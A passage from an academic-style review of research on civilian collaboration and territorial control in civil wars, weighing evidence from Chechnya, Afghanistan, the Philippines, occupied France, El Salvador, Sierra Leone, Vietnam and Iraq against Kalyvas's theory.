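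The militias also pushed some of the violence outside Chechnya. After suicide bombers attacked the Moscow metro in March 2010, Lyall argued that the insurgents had turned to such attacks because they were losing in Chechnya. By then, many of the remaining fighters had moved to Dagestan and Ingushetia, and the militias' brutality was still driving a trickle of new recruits into the forests.

### When insurgents kill each other

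Some insurgents change sides because they are more afraid of other insurgents than of the government. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, calls this "fratricidal flipping". He developed the idea by studying Sunni insurgents in Iraq, then examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where some groups defected and others didn't.

A faction that is losing a fight with its rivals may turn to the army for protection, even if it still wants what it originally fought for. As in Kalyvas's model, the faction is seeking safety, but the danger comes from people who were supposed to be on its side. Such infighting also gives a government a way to win collaborators in places it doesn't yet control, which Kalyvas's model leaves out because it has only two armed groups. Chechnya's insurgents were also bitterly divided, which may have made the Kadyrovs' offers more attractive.

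### Harm from foreigners and harm from the Taliban

Attack counts don't measure what villagers thought of the people who hurt them. Asking villagers directly in a war zone is unlikely to work much better, because they may suspect that the interviewer works for the army or the insurgents. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) used indirect questions in Afghanistan to get around this problem.

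They surveyed people in five mostly Pashtun provinces. Most of the Taliban are Pashtun too, and Hanson notes in *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan* that the Taliban had strong support in many parts of the south and east. Their main foreign opponent was the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF).

The method, an endorsement experiment, measures attitudes toward an armed group indirectly. Respondents, randomly split into three groups, all give their opinion of a policy, such as prison reform. One group hears that the Taliban support the policy, another hears that ISAF supports it, and the third hears no endorsement. Suppose that 60% approve of the policy with no endorsement and 50% approve when the Taliban endorse it. Because these two groups are alike on average, the 10-point drop must come from the Taliban's endorsement.

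This protects respondents because nobody can read a person's allegiance from a single answer. A man who rejects the policy after hearing the Taliban's name might dislike the Taliban or just the policy, so support can be inferred only from averages across respondents. Lyall and colleagues pooled four such questions so that the result wouldn't depend on one policy, and separately asked respondents about their experience of violence by each side.

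They found that people whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. A later summary, *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban* (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2014), describes the increase in support for the Taliban from ISAF's violence as large, and the decrease from the Taliban's own violence as modest.

This is hard to explain if people care only about their safety, because comparable harm from either side should then push them towards the other to a similar degree. A more natural explanation is that people judge violence partly by who commits it. They may excuse a fellow Pashtun who hurts them as someone who made a mistake or had no choice, but take the same act by a foreigner as proof of what foreigners are like.

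A defender of the security-based account could reply that ISAF was going to leave, perhaps within a few years, and the Taliban were not, so someone the Taliban had beaten would gain little by siding with ISAF. The Taliban's violence may also have been more selective, so people thought they could avoid it by changing their behaviour. Both replies explain behaviour better than attitudes. A villager can be too frightened to help ISAF and still think worse of the Taliban, and the indirect questions should detect that if respondents felt safe enough to answer freely. In a Taliban-held village, some may have been afraid to reject anything associated with the Taliban.

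Support may also have come before harm. ISAF presumably fought more where the Taliban were popular, so people there were more likely to be hurt by foreign soldiers. When it was unclear whose shell had hit a house, people who already liked the Taliban may have been more likely to blame ISAF. Because the survey randomized only the endorsements and not exposure to violence, the link between harm and support is less certain than the term "endorsement experiment" suggests.

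The same research found that small, targeted aid programmes for people harmed by ISAF could reverse much of the shift towards the Taliban. Kalyvas's model can explain why someone might cooperate in return for money. It is less clear why compensation would change people's views of the two sides when their village remained just as dangerous, unless it made them blame ISAF less.

However, blame doesn't simply follow ethnicity. The *kadyrovtsy* were Chechens, but thousands of Chechens still want revenge on them. The *kadyrovtsy* fought for Moscow, whereas the Taliban fought the foreigners, so people may be more forgiving of violence by their own group when they don't see it as serving an outside power.

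## The Philippines and occupied France: does support come before control?

In Chechnya, defectors helped Russia gain ground, and Russia's gains then produced more defectors. If this happens elsewhere, the basic evidence for Kalyvas's theory is hard to interpret. Rebels may settle where people already help them. In that case, villagers under rebel rule will help the rebels more than other villagers do, even if control doesn't change anyone's behavior.

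Suppose that half of 100 villages sympathise with the rebels and half are hostile. In the sympathetic villages, 80% of households feed the rebels, and in the hostile ones 20% do, whoever is in control. The rebels take over 40 sympathetic villages and 10 hostile ones. In the villages they hold, 68% of households feed them, compared with 32% elsewhere. A researcher could easily attribute this 36-point gap to control, although it comes entirely from which villages the rebels took over.

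The gap can also grow because people move. If government supporters flee a village when the rebels arrive, the remaining population will look more loyal to the rebels even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Weber, who studied displacement during the war in Iraq, argues that people who flee also change the balance of control in the places they move to.

### Kalyvas's defence

Kalyvas argues that control depends mainly on military effectiveness and geography, which would mean that rebels mostly can't choose the friendliest villages. His stronger argument is that collaboration changes when control does, as it did in the Vietnamese refugee camps. In the example above, if sympathies explained collaboration, 80% of households would still feed the rebels after an army captured a sympathetic village. If the figure instead fell to 30% soon after the army arrived, the villagers' original sympathies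 couldn't explain the fall.

However, military effectiveness partly depends on civilians, as Kalyvas's own theory implies. An army wins more fights if villagers tell it where the guerrillas sleep. Armies short of soldiers may also prefer to garrison friendly villages. Geography may not be independent of civilian support either, because remote mountain villages are often poor and neglected by the state, which may be why their residents prefer the rebels.

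Timing can mislead us too. A village may turn against the rebels and then let the army in. If we only see the army arrive and open collaboration follow, we will wrongly conclude that control came before support.

### Organised villages in the Philippines

Rubin (2020), in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, asked how civilians influence which villages rebels control. He studied the communist insurgency in the Philippines and focused on villagers' ability to act together, which he calls a community's collective action capacity, rather than on which side they preferred.

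Rubin used a household census from 2008 to 2010 to map kinship ties within each village, on the theory that well-connected families find it easier to act together. He also tried simpler measures, such as the share of possible ties that existed and how many households belonged to the largest connected group. He measured rebel control with the Philippine military's yearly intelligence assessments of villages from 2011 to 2014.

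Rubin expected that a village's ability to act together would have opposite effects in different places. A well-organised village can supply rebels with food, money and information more efficiently, but it can also demand more from them in return. How much it demands depends on what the state already provides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling a loosely connected village is worth 10 to the rebels and ruling a tightly connected one is worth 20. Where the state provides almost nothing, both villages accept minimal rebel government because even that is an improvement. Providing it subtracts 5 from the value of the loose village and 8 from the value of the tight one, so the rebels gain 5 and 12 and prefer the tight village. Now suppose the state runs a decent school and clinic. The loose village still can't bargain for much, so governing it subtracts 8 and the rebels gain 2. The tight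 village can insist on services as good as the state's, which would subtract 25. The rebels would lose 5 by ruling it, so they stay away from it.

Rubin found this pattern. Greater capacity went with more rebel control in neglected areas but deterred it where state services were better. Rough terrain alone might explain why rebels hold neglected villages, but it has trouble explaining why they favour the better-connected ones and avoid well-connected villages where services are better.

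The result is evidence against Kalyvas's assumption that control depends very little on residents. But it doesn't show that popular support comes before control, because a village can be well organised even if its residents don't support the rebels. In Rubin's account, rebels also anticipate how much collaboration they will get once they are in control, which is compatible with control producing that collaboration.

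There are two reasons for caution. The insurgency was about forty years old by the time of the census, so rebel rule could have affected which families stayed in a village and who married whom. The intelligence officers may also have been more likely to rate a village as rebel-controlled if its residents were good at keeping quiet. Rubin's dissertation, *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* (2018), adds more detail on how communities dealt with the rebels, using interviews from 75 randomly selected villages in eastern Mindanao.

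### When armed groups agree to share control

Armed groups can also affect who controls territory by making deals with each other, as they did in Binh Nghia. In data on African conflicts that Kikuta and colleagues cite, 34% of territorial transfers between 2019 and 2023 involved no violence. During the Bosnian War, UN peacekeepers intercepted a call in which a Muslim commander and a Serb commander discussed the price for Serb guns to shell the Croats.

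Kikuta and colleagues therefore add a bargaining stage to their simplified version of Kalyvas's model. An armed group first offers its rival a share of control over an area. If the rival refuses, they fight, and the winner takes control of the whole area. The group then faces possible defectors, as in the simpler version.

Suppose a group has even odds of winning a battle that would lower each side's payoff by 0.1. Full control is worth 1, a successful betrayal transfers 0.4 from the group to its rival, and civilians betray the group unless it has more than two-thirds control. If the group fights, it has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 0.4. After the 0.1 lost in the battle itself, fighting is worth 0.2 on average.

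If the group intends to kill suspected defectors, the rival will let it have at most 57% control, because the rival would do better by fighting than by accepting less than 43%. At 57% control, the group has a 43% chance of killing the wrong person. Whether to accept this deal depends on how much extra damage such a mistake does:

- If it costs the group 0.25, the deal is worth 0.57 − 0.43 × (0.4 + 0.25), or 0.29. The group shares control and kills suspects.
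- If it costs 0.55, the same deal is worth only 0.16. Sharing control and tolerating betrayal would be worth about 0.18, so the group fights. The winner then has full control and no need to kill civilians.

If half of all areas have each kind of group, shared control causes killing in only half the areas. The second kind of group would let suspects go if it had to accept 57% control, because its average loss would be 0.41 if it killed them and 0.40 if it did nothing. But a researcher would see killings in every area with shared control and none in areas with full control, so a simple comparison would give twice the true effect.

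Kikuta and colleagues argue that simple regressions overstate the effect of partial control, because groups accept partial control where violence against civilians works well and also use more violence there.

To test how much this might matter, they reanalysed Kalyvas and Kocher's Vietnamese hamlet data. They imagined an additional factor, the effectiveness of violence, and varied how strongly it was related to Vietcong killings. If the relationship was at least as strong as the one between killings and a hamlet being contested, they could no longer be confident that the Vietcong killed most where they were dominant but not in full control. They think the relationship probably is that strong. However, the data don't measure how well violence worked, so the test shows only that the original result could be wrong.

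Their main historical example supports a different part of Kalyvas's argument. In 2002 the Sri Lankan government signed a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers, who were separatist insurgents, and allowed their members to visit government-held areas. The Tigers then recruited a gardener who worked next door to the foreign minister in the capital, Colombo. They warned the gardener of "drastic consequences" if he refused. He filmed the minister's home and copied a key to the neighbouring house, from which gunmen shot the minister in 2005.

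The ceasefire gave the Tigers access to Colombo without changing what its residents thought of them, so the gardener seems to have defected because government control weakened. But he is only one man, and we don't know whether he would have helped them without the ceasefire.

### The line through occupied France

France seemed to offer a cleaner test of how the form of rule affects behaviour. The 1940 armistice divided the country along a Line of Demarcation. German forces governed one side directly, and the French government at Vichy governed the other.

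Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the line as a natural experiment, an event that assigns people to different conditions almost as a lottery would. They argued that the line's exact local route was arbitrary, so municipalities just on either side should have been alike before the occupation. This let them compare the two sides using the same logic as the rounding design in Vietnam.

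They found less resistance on the Vichy side. They attribute this to political co-optation: French groups that had a share of power were less likely to resist, and violent resistance was greater where excluded groups were dominant. This would be an important qualification to Kalyvas's theory, because it would mean that people respond to who governs them as well as to how firmly they are governed.

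Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied in *Lines of Demarcation* that the Germans had drawn the line to keep important railways on their side. Three days before the armistice delegations met, Hitler gave his generals seven guidelines. The only one about the shape of the zones concerned transport connections. General Alfred Jodl drew the line on a map so that an east–west route from Belfort to Nantes and a north–south route from Tours to the Spanish border would stay under German control.

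The Resistance and the Allies wanted to destroy these railways. In the four French departments that Ferwerda and Miller studied, double-track lines, which tended to be the main ones, ran through only 17% of the municipalities, but those municipalities had 78% of the sabotage attacks.

Kocher and Monteiro checked whether the zones still differed once they separated municipalities with double-track railways from the rest. The table shows the average number of sabotage attacks per municipality, using Ferwerda and Miller's own counts.

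| Distance from the line | Double-track railway: German side | Double-track railway: Vichy side | No double-track railway: German side | No double-track railway: Vichy side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 3.41 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Within 10 km | 2.81 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Within 20 km | 2.57 | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Railways make a very large difference in every row, while the zones make little difference. The largest gap between the zones is within 5 km, but only 31 municipalities there had double-track lines. None of the differences between the zones is statistically significant.

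The counts behind the last row show how differences in railways could have made German rule appear to increase attacks in the original result. About 28% of the German-side municipalities had a double-track railway, compared with 10% on the Vichy side. Overall, the German side had 0.80 attacks per municipality and the Vichy side had 0.41, but this difference disappears when we compare municipalities with the same kind of railway.

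The timing of the attacks is also a problem for Ferwerda and Miller. Only 32 of the 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates had happened by the time the Germans dismantled the line in early 1943, and most came after the Allied landings in June 1944. By then, resistance fighters living in the former Vichy zone could easily have travelled a few kilometres to blow up a railway on the other side.

In a 2015 response, Ferwerda and Miller argued, by Kocher and Monteiro's account, that many local factors had influenced the line's route and that German commanders had adjusted it on the ground. In two of the departments, the main railway was about 20 km from the line, so it could hardly explain differences close to the line. Ferwerda and Miller also adjusted for the total length of track, counting double track twice, and still found more railway sabotage on the German side. They argued that resistance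 groups were mostly local, and in one department had different organisations in the two zones even after 1942.

Kocher and Monteiro accept that the Germans had concerns besides railways and that most resistance members were local. But they object that counting a main line as only twice as important as a branch line hides the targets that mattered. Ferwerda and Miller found no significant difference between the zones in sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway. Railways also tend to run near cities, roads and factories, so adjusting for track length wouldn't make the two sides of the demarcation line alike. Le Creusot, a town the demarcation line kept in German hands, had France's most important munitions factories.

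Kocher and Monteiro make the stronger argument. Ferwerda and Miller could still be right that sharing power reduces resistance, but comparing the two sides of the line can't show it if the Germans put the best targets on their own side. *Lines of Demarcation* argues more generally that a natural experiment is no more reliable than the historical research into who received which treatment and why.

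The same researchers' wider work on France also suggests that people's prewar political commitments continued to affect what they did under occupation. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* reports a preliminary finding that both repression and resistance depended on how many political extremists, left and right, a place had.

### Measuring control without assuming the answer

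The attacks in France were a poor guide to where the Resistance had supporters, because they happened along railway lines. This is also a problem for inferring control from violence.

Researchers are tempted to do so because good data on control are scarce. Kalyvas spent years on his village histories, and few armies have left records like the American hamlet ratings. Weber combined hand-coding with machine learning to produce monthly data on control, but no similar data exist for most wars.

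*Territorial control in civil wars* (Anders 2020) estimates control from rebels' tactics, using data on violent events that are available for many countries. Anders assumes that rebels use less terrorism where they have control and prefer conventional attacks, which require more control. In her Hidden Markov Model, control is unobserved, usually persists over time, and affects the attacks we observe.

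This simplified example uses made-up numbers. Last month, the model's estimate of the chance that rebels controlled a district was 30%. Control stays the same from one month to the next 90% of the time, so before looking at this month's attacks the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. Then rebels attack an army base. Such attacks happen in 50% of months under rebel control and 10% under government control, so the chance of rebel control rises to 72%. Market bombings happen in 10% of months under rebel control and 40% under government control, so if the rebels had bombed a market instead, the chance would have fallen to 11%.

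These estimates could be useful for studying questions such as whether children in rebel-held areas go to school. But using them to test whether control reduces terrorism would be circular. The model uses a lack of terrorism as evidence of rebel control, so estimated control and low terrorism will be correlated even if control doesn't reduce terrorism.

Measures of control that don't use violence can also be circular. Paying taxes is a form of collaboration, so if a village's rating depends partly on whether the state can collect taxes there, as it does for Kalyvas's zone 5, control and collaboration will be related by definition. Even soldiers' freedom of movement depends partly on whether villagers warn the guerrillas that soldiers are coming.

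### What would settle it

A convincing test needs control to change for reasons that have nothing to do with the residents. Kikuta and colleagues discuss one attempt, by Liu, who used distance from a neighbouring country that sponsored rebels to predict where the rebels had control. This works only if distance affects the outcome through control alone. But rebels near their sponsor may also be better armed, which could change how they fight and whom they kill even in places where they have no more control. Kikuta and colleagues know of no study that has used a sharp boundary or threshold to isolate the effect of control itself. (The rounding in Vietnam changed which hamlets the Americans bombed, not which ones they garrisoned.)

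Researchers might have a better opportunity when a crisis elsewhere forces an army to withdraw garrisons. Suppose it closes every post with fewer than 30 soldiers. Villages that had 29 soldiers should be much like villages that had 30, provided that nobody adjusted the numbers to protect a favoured village and the cut-off didn't affect anything else, such as aid. Researchers would need to know how much villagers had helped each side before the withdrawal, and to track the same people afterwards, including those who left.

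Researchers would also have to compare all the villages that lost their garrisons with all those that kept them, whether or not rebels moved in. Rebels could still choose which of the villages without garrisons to occupy, so looking only at the villages they chose would again leave open whether support came before control.

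## El Salvador and Sierra Leone: joining from conviction, for safety or under force

An armed group needs food, information and recruits even before it controls any territory. People who help it at that stage can't be doing so because it rules their village, and they usually take more risk than those who help later. If belief in a cause leads people to collaborate, it should matter most among these early helpers.

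*Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* (Wood 2003) makes the strongest case that conviction influences civilian collaboration. In El Salvador's civil war, which ended in 1992, the FMLN, a guerrilla alliance, fought a government allied with the big landowners. Wood did 26 months of fieldwork and interviewed more than 200 civilians in five contested areas. She asked campesinos, the rural poor, why they had or hadn't helped the insurgents.

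The helpers supplied the guerrillas with tortillas and information, and many died for doing so. The war killed more than 75,000 people, about one in 56 Salvadorans. In 1981 alone, the Catholic Church's human rights office in the capital recorded 12,501 political murders. Of the victims whose occupation it knew, 76% were campesinos.

### Helping when others got the same benefits

If the insurgents win land reform, campesinos benefit whether or not they helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campesino gains 50 from reform and loses 100 by dying. Carrying food to the guerrillas raises the chance of dying by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 2. If it also raises the chance of victory by one in 100,000, the expected gain is 0.0005. The campesino does better to stay at home and let others take the risk, which economists call free riding. Mancur Olson, who set out this problem in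 1965, concluded that people will keep up a burdensome common effort only if someone forces them to or gives contributors something that others can't have.

Wood found that the FMLN gave its civilian helpers very little that other civilians couldn't get. From about 1984, anyone who stayed in the contested areas could farm land that the landlords had abandoned. About two-thirds of the campesinos there did so without actively helping the insurgents, and the other third could have done the same.

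Social background didn't explain well who supported the insurgents either, because both their supporters and the government's informants came from many different poor rural backgrounds. Pressure from close-knit communities was also a weak explanation, because migration and the spread of large estates had broken up El Salvador's traditional peasant communities long before the war.

The need for protection is the motive that would best fit Kalyvas's theory, and it explains why some people fled with guerrilla units during the army's worst violence in the early 1980s. But many of them later went home or to the cities and gave the guerrillas no further help. For most of the war, the FMLN could offer little protection in the areas Wood studied.

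### Defiance and pride

Wood concludes that people helped for moral and emotional reasons. Many had joined protests before the war because they had become convinced that God wanted social justice. As government violence worsened, some expressed their outrage and defied the authorities by helping the guerrillas. Olson's argument hardly applies to this motive, because people value their own defiance even if the insurgents lose.

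People also enjoyed acting successfully on their own behalf after a lifetime of taking orders. Wood calls this the "pleasure of agency" in a later passage that Milan quotes in *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*. One member of a land defence committee told her that he didn't know whether incomes would rise, but that they had won one thing, "that we not be seen as slaves."

Some people thought helping was worthwhile whatever anyone else did. Wood argues that for others, the value of helping depended on how many people they expected to take part, because acting together was safer and more satisfying.

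Suppose that a woman's sense of duty is worth 2 to her, and that acting with others adds up to 3 more, depending on the share of her neighbours, *n*, who also help. The danger costs her 4 if she acts alone and 2 if everyone helps. She helps if

2 + 3*n* > 4 − 2*n*

which means that at least 40% of her neighbours have to be helping already. A more committed neighbour, whose sense of duty is worth 5, would help even if nobody else did. If the army now doubles the danger, the first woman needs more than 86% of her neighbours to help and the committed one needs 43%. Nobody is willing to go first, although their convictions haven't changed.

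### What the soldiers allowed

The town of Tierra Blanca shows how much the local balance of force affected what people could do. Before the war, almost everyone there worked on the Hacienda California, a vast estate with its own fortified guard post. When the workers struck for higher wages in 1979, the National Guard responded with growing violence. Many residents fled, and many others began secretly supporting the insurgents.

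The landowners left too, and in 1983 people began planting corn on the estate, at first in secret. The government then strengthened its hold on the town, the owners' representatives came back from time to time, and residents paid rent for the land. In May 1991, during peace talks, members of a local cooperative seized the whole estate. When a commercial farmer who had leased it arrived with the National Guard, the cooperative members blocked the entrance in front of journalists.

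Residents went from secret help to paying rent to open defiance as the danger changed. Wood similarly writes that collective action spread again later in the war as state terror decreased. She explains why people wanted to act, but soldiers strongly influenced when they could.

Wood also asked members of cooperatives to draw maps of their land before and after the war. One pair, from a neighbouring estate, shows cotton fields, an airstrip and a National Guard barracks before the war, and plots of corn and sesame that about 175 cooperative members farmed after it. Wood checked such claims against what she saw on her travels and the land records of the insurgents, the government and the United Nations. The maps are therefore good evidence of what people did, which interviews about motives can't provide.

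The interviews have two weaknesses. First, people who came through the war with land and a new standing in their community have reason to remember themselves as principled and brave. Second, by late 1991 people could gain from occupying land, because the two sides had agreed in September that campesinos occupying land would get title to it. The Tierra Blanca cooperative eventually won part of the estate. Wood replies that people already had the use of abandoned land, but owning land is worth more than using an absent landlord's. This second objection mostly affects the late occupations, since it can't explain why people took food to the guerrillas in 1982.

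### Fighters on both sides in Sierra Leone

Wood's evidence comes from a war in which many poor people shared the insurgents' cause. Participation in Sierra Leone's war, which ended in 2002, is harder to explain by conviction. The rebels, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), were notorious for abducting recruits, many of them children. Local militias known as the Civil Defence Forces fought them on the government's side.

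In the summer of 2003, Humphreys and Weinstein (2004) surveyed a representative sample of 1,043 former combatants from all factions and regions. They also surveyed about 200 people who hadn't fought. Researchers often interview only those who joined, but a motive that every fighter reports may be just as common among people who stayed at home.

A sample like this can show which characteristics were associated with fighting, but not what share of the population fought, because the researchers decided how many fighters to interview. If 60% of fighters and 40% of non-fighters had been poor, for example, the odds of being poor would be 1.5 for fighters and 0.67 for non-fighters, so poor people would have had 2.25 times the odds of fighting that other people had.

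In *Who Fights?*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2008) used the survey to test explanations that researchers usually treat as rivals, such as grievance, material reward and social ties. They found some support for all of them. Poverty, lack of access to education and political alienation predicted joining the rebels, which fits a grievance theory, but they also predicted joining the forces that fought the rebels.

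This makes it harder to treat poverty among rebels as proof that they were rebelling against poverty. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that such hardships may make people more willing to take part in violence of any kind, or easier for elites to manipulate. Someone who thinks grievances drive rebellion could reply that the two sides had different grievances. A poor farmer, for example, might have joined the militia because he had a grievance against the RUF for burning his village, rather than one against the state.

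Abduction makes the data on the rebels even harder to interpret. Suppose the RUF raided remote farming villages, seized one young person in ten regardless of their views, and never reached the richer parts of the capital. Poverty and lack of schooling would then predict RUF membership even if nobody had chosen to join. Fighters' own accounts can't fully show who volunteered, because the researchers surveyed them shortly before a war crimes court began its trials, when former rebels had good reason to say they had been forced.

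Abducted fighters are an extreme case of the coercion Kalyvas describes, since they served whoever held them. But the survey covers people who fought, and most civilians in irregular wars never do, so it provides little evidence about why villagers gave either side food or information.

### Is staying out any safer?

Olson's problem arises only if helping is more dangerous than staying at home. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that researchers have assumed this without checking. They criticize Wood for this, noting that the murder figures show that being a poor farmer in El Salvador was very dangerous, but not that farmers who helped the insurgents were in more danger than those who didn't.

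Insurgents have warning systems, bunkers, safe houses and training in how to hide, while ordinary villagers have none of these and may see no reason to run. When Germans were about to raid one Greek village, a man warned several suspected Communists. The real collaborators escaped, but one of the men he warned had left the party and thought he had nothing to fear, so he stayed and the Germans executed him. In December 1981, the Salvadoran army killed about 1,000 people at El Mozote. Around 70% of the village's prewar inhabitants had already left, and those who remained were the least politically committed.

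Joining an armed group is sometimes the safest choice. The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna interviewed women in rural El Salvador and found that a significant number, whom she called "reluctant" guerrillas, had joined mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign.

Kalyvas and Kocher measured the danger using the database of the Phoenix Program, which tracked suspected Vietcong agents. Officials "confirmed" a suspect if three independent sources or one irrefutable source had named them. The table shows what happened to suspects from January 1971 until the database closed.

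| | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suspects | 8,079 | 50,889 |
| Killed | 5% | 20% |
| Captured | 1% | 32% |
| Changed sides | under 1% | 15% |
| Still at large | 94% | 32% |

Kalyvas and Kocher infer that most confirmed suspects were real agents, who knew how to escape, and that many unconfirmed suspects were innocent people, who didn't. Using a simple model, they estimate that the programme killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. For killings alone, their lowest estimate is 4.7 innocent people for every real agent.

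These estimates are probably far too high. Douglass found that officials had entered most of the records only after the suspect's death, capture or defection. Suppose that everyone in a database really was Vietcong. The police open confirmed files on 100 agents and catch six of them. Soldiers kill or capture 50 others on operations, and clerks then open an unconfirmed file on each. There are also unconfirmed files on 45 agents who are still free. In this database, the authorities would have killed or captured 6% of confirmed suspects and 53% of unconfirmed ones, almost exactly as in the real one, even though none of the suspects was innocent.

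Kalyvas and Kocher considered whether suspects who survived longer were more likely to be confirmed. They doubted it, partly because captured suspects, whom interrogators could question at length, were even less likely to be confirmed than dead ones. But their reasoning doesn't account for files that clerks opened only after a capture.

Their figures from the Argolid are more useful, because they cover a whole region. Between September 1943 and September 1944, the two sides killed about 4.8% of civilian men of military age. Of roughly 500 rebels, 20 died in action, as did 14 of roughly 300 militiamen who fought for the Germans. That is 4.25% of all fighters. (Kalyvas and Kocher also compare the civilian figure with one of 0.25%, but they get this by dividing the dead fighters by all men of military age, most of whom never fought. It doesn't measure how dangerous fighting was.)

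A gap of about half a percentage point, which five more dead fighters would have closed, is too small to show that fighting was safer. The figure of 500 also appears to be the strength of a whole regiment, which recruited in a neighbouring area as well. If only half of its men came from the Argolid, 8% of the local rebels died. Even so, 8% against 4.8% is a much smaller difference than most people would expect between a guerrilla and a farmer. The rebels also killed about half of the civilians who died, so some of the danger of staying out came from the group a man might have joined.

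### The first helpers and the majority

If joining adds little danger, conviction becomes a better explanation of who joins, as Kalyvas and Kocher recognise. To see why, suppose in the loyalty formula from earlier sections that death counts as a loss of 100 and that people who stay out have a 4% risk of being killed. If helping raises the risk to 5%, anyone who values helping at more than about 1 will help, so a mild grievance is enough. If it raises the risk to 24%, only people who value helping at more than about 26 will.

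Kalyvas and Kocher seek to explain why large numbers of followers join a rebellion. They set aside its founders, whom they describe as strongly motivated and willing to take high risks. Wood's early helpers were not founders, but many helped when the danger was extreme and the insurgents could do little for them. They also benefited less from joining than full-time guerrillas did, because a fighter could retreat to the hills with the unit, while a woman who cooked for the guerrillas usually kept living where the army could find her. Wood's interviews are therefore the best evidence here on early, dangerous help, and they support conviction as the motive. The reluctant guerrillas and the Argolid figures concern people who joined once violence had become widespread, when safety was a much stronger reason to join.

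Most people did neither. The two-thirds of campesinos who farmed abandoned land without helping the FMLN are closer to the majority Kalyvas has in mind, as are the Tierra Blanca tenants who paid rent when the government was strong there. In the Argolid, Kalyvas and Kocher found that most civilians who died had done little for either side beyond routine compliance with whoever held their village.

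But a committed minority can affect what the majority later has to comply with. Wood credits campesino support with much of the FMLN's expansion early in the war, so the beliefs of perhaps a third of the people helped keep the government from fully controlling these areas. In Tierra Blanca, tenants paid rent for several years, but not all of them came to believe that the landlords deserved it. When the danger fell, the tenants' cooperative elected militant leaders and took the land.

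## Iraq: communities that turned against the armed group ruling them

Between 2004 and 2006, several Sunni tribes in western Iraq tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), an insurgent group with a strong hold on many Sunni areas. Unlike the tenants of Tierra Blanca, they did so while the group could still kill them for it.

AQI had gained ground by exploiting Sunni grievances. As Revkin and Ahram (2020) describe in *Perspectives on the rebel social contract*, it promised to drive out the American occupiers and overthrow a government dominated by Shia Muslims, whose beliefs it considered heresy. Other Sunni insurgents fought alongside it. But AQI treated Sunnis brutally too, and it seized income from local smuggling, so some of its allies began looking for a way out of the alliance.

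### Four failed revolts

*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro 2012) describes four failed attempts to change sides before one succeeded. In one of them, in early 2004, the Albu Nimr, a large tribe in Anbar province, offered its men as local police in return for American money, weapons and support. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with the tribe, while most of their other troops in the province concentrated on the city of Fallujah. AQI killed many of the tribesmen that summer, others left, and the alliance collapsed.

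The next spring, another tribe formed the Hamza Brigade to resist AQI in the town of al-Qaim. By May it was asking for American help. American troops launched an operation nearby but didn't coordinate it with the brigade, and by September AQI had driven the brigade out of town. A third group, the Desert Protectors, broke down because the Americans insisted that its members serve away from home, and about a third of them resigned.

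The Anbar People's Council came closest to succeeding. Seventeen tribal elders founded it in late 2005, and many of its members were insurgents who resented AQI's crimes and its seizure of their smuggling income. In January 2006, AQI bombed a police station during one of the council's recruitment drives, killing 70 people. By the end of the month, it had also killed almost half the founders, and the council disbanded.

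The council had much wider popular support than the tribe that started the successful revolt later that year. If support alone decided who controls a place, the council should have done better.

### The revolt that spread

In autumn 2006 Sheikh Sattar of the Albu Risha, a smaller tribe than the Albu Nimr, agreed to help American forces around Anbar's capital, Ramadi, in exchange for protection. The Anbar Awakening began with this agreement. The local American commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, was already experimenting with foot patrols and small bases among the population.

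In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", a reinforcement of about 30,000 troops. General David Petraeus, the new American commander in Iraq, made methods like MacFarland's standard across the country. The Awakening spread too. The Americans paid local volunteers, whom they called the Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each, and by the end of the year they numbered 100,000. Many were former insurgents. AQI and other holdouts attacked the volunteers' checkpoints and assassinated their leaders, and a bomb killed Sattar in 2007. But this time American troops defended the volunteers, and the movement survived.

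The Iraqi government had not won over the volunteers. They made their agreements with American officers, and many of their leaders asked the Americans to keep Iraqi government forces out of their areas. Biddle and colleagues found no evidence that better public services had changed the volunteers' minds.

### Troops, defectors or both?

Violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007. Biddle and colleagues tested whether the surge could have caused this drop without the Awakening, using 193,264 military incident reports and interviews with 70 officers from the American-led Coalition. They learned from the interviews the month in which the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas, and compared the trend in violence over the three months before with the trend over the three months after.

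They measured violence as a percentage of each area's worst month, so that quiet and violent areas would count equally. On average, it fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the volunteers started and by 5.8 points a month afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. In the 15 areas where violence was still at least half its peak, it had been rising by about 7 points a month before the volunteers started and fell by about 11 points a month afterwards.

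Biddle and colleagues estimate that, at the earlier rate of decline, violence could have taken more than three years at surge troop levels to fall as far as it did within months. They conclude that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary. The Sons of Iraq reduced the number of insurgents and told the Americans who and where the remaining ones were, while the Americans protected the Sons of Iraq.

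The evidence that the volunteers mattered is fairly good, but their start dates weren't random. In 12 of the 38 areas they started in May or June 2007, just as violence was starting to fall across the country, so anything else that changed that spring would also look like an effect of the volunteers. Biddle and colleagues count only three areas that clearly support the surge alone as the explanation. They get this low number by finding special circumstances, such as unusually high numbers of troops, in the other 11 areas that didn't fit their theory. These explanations are plausible, but Biddle and colleagues looked for them mainly where their theory had failed.

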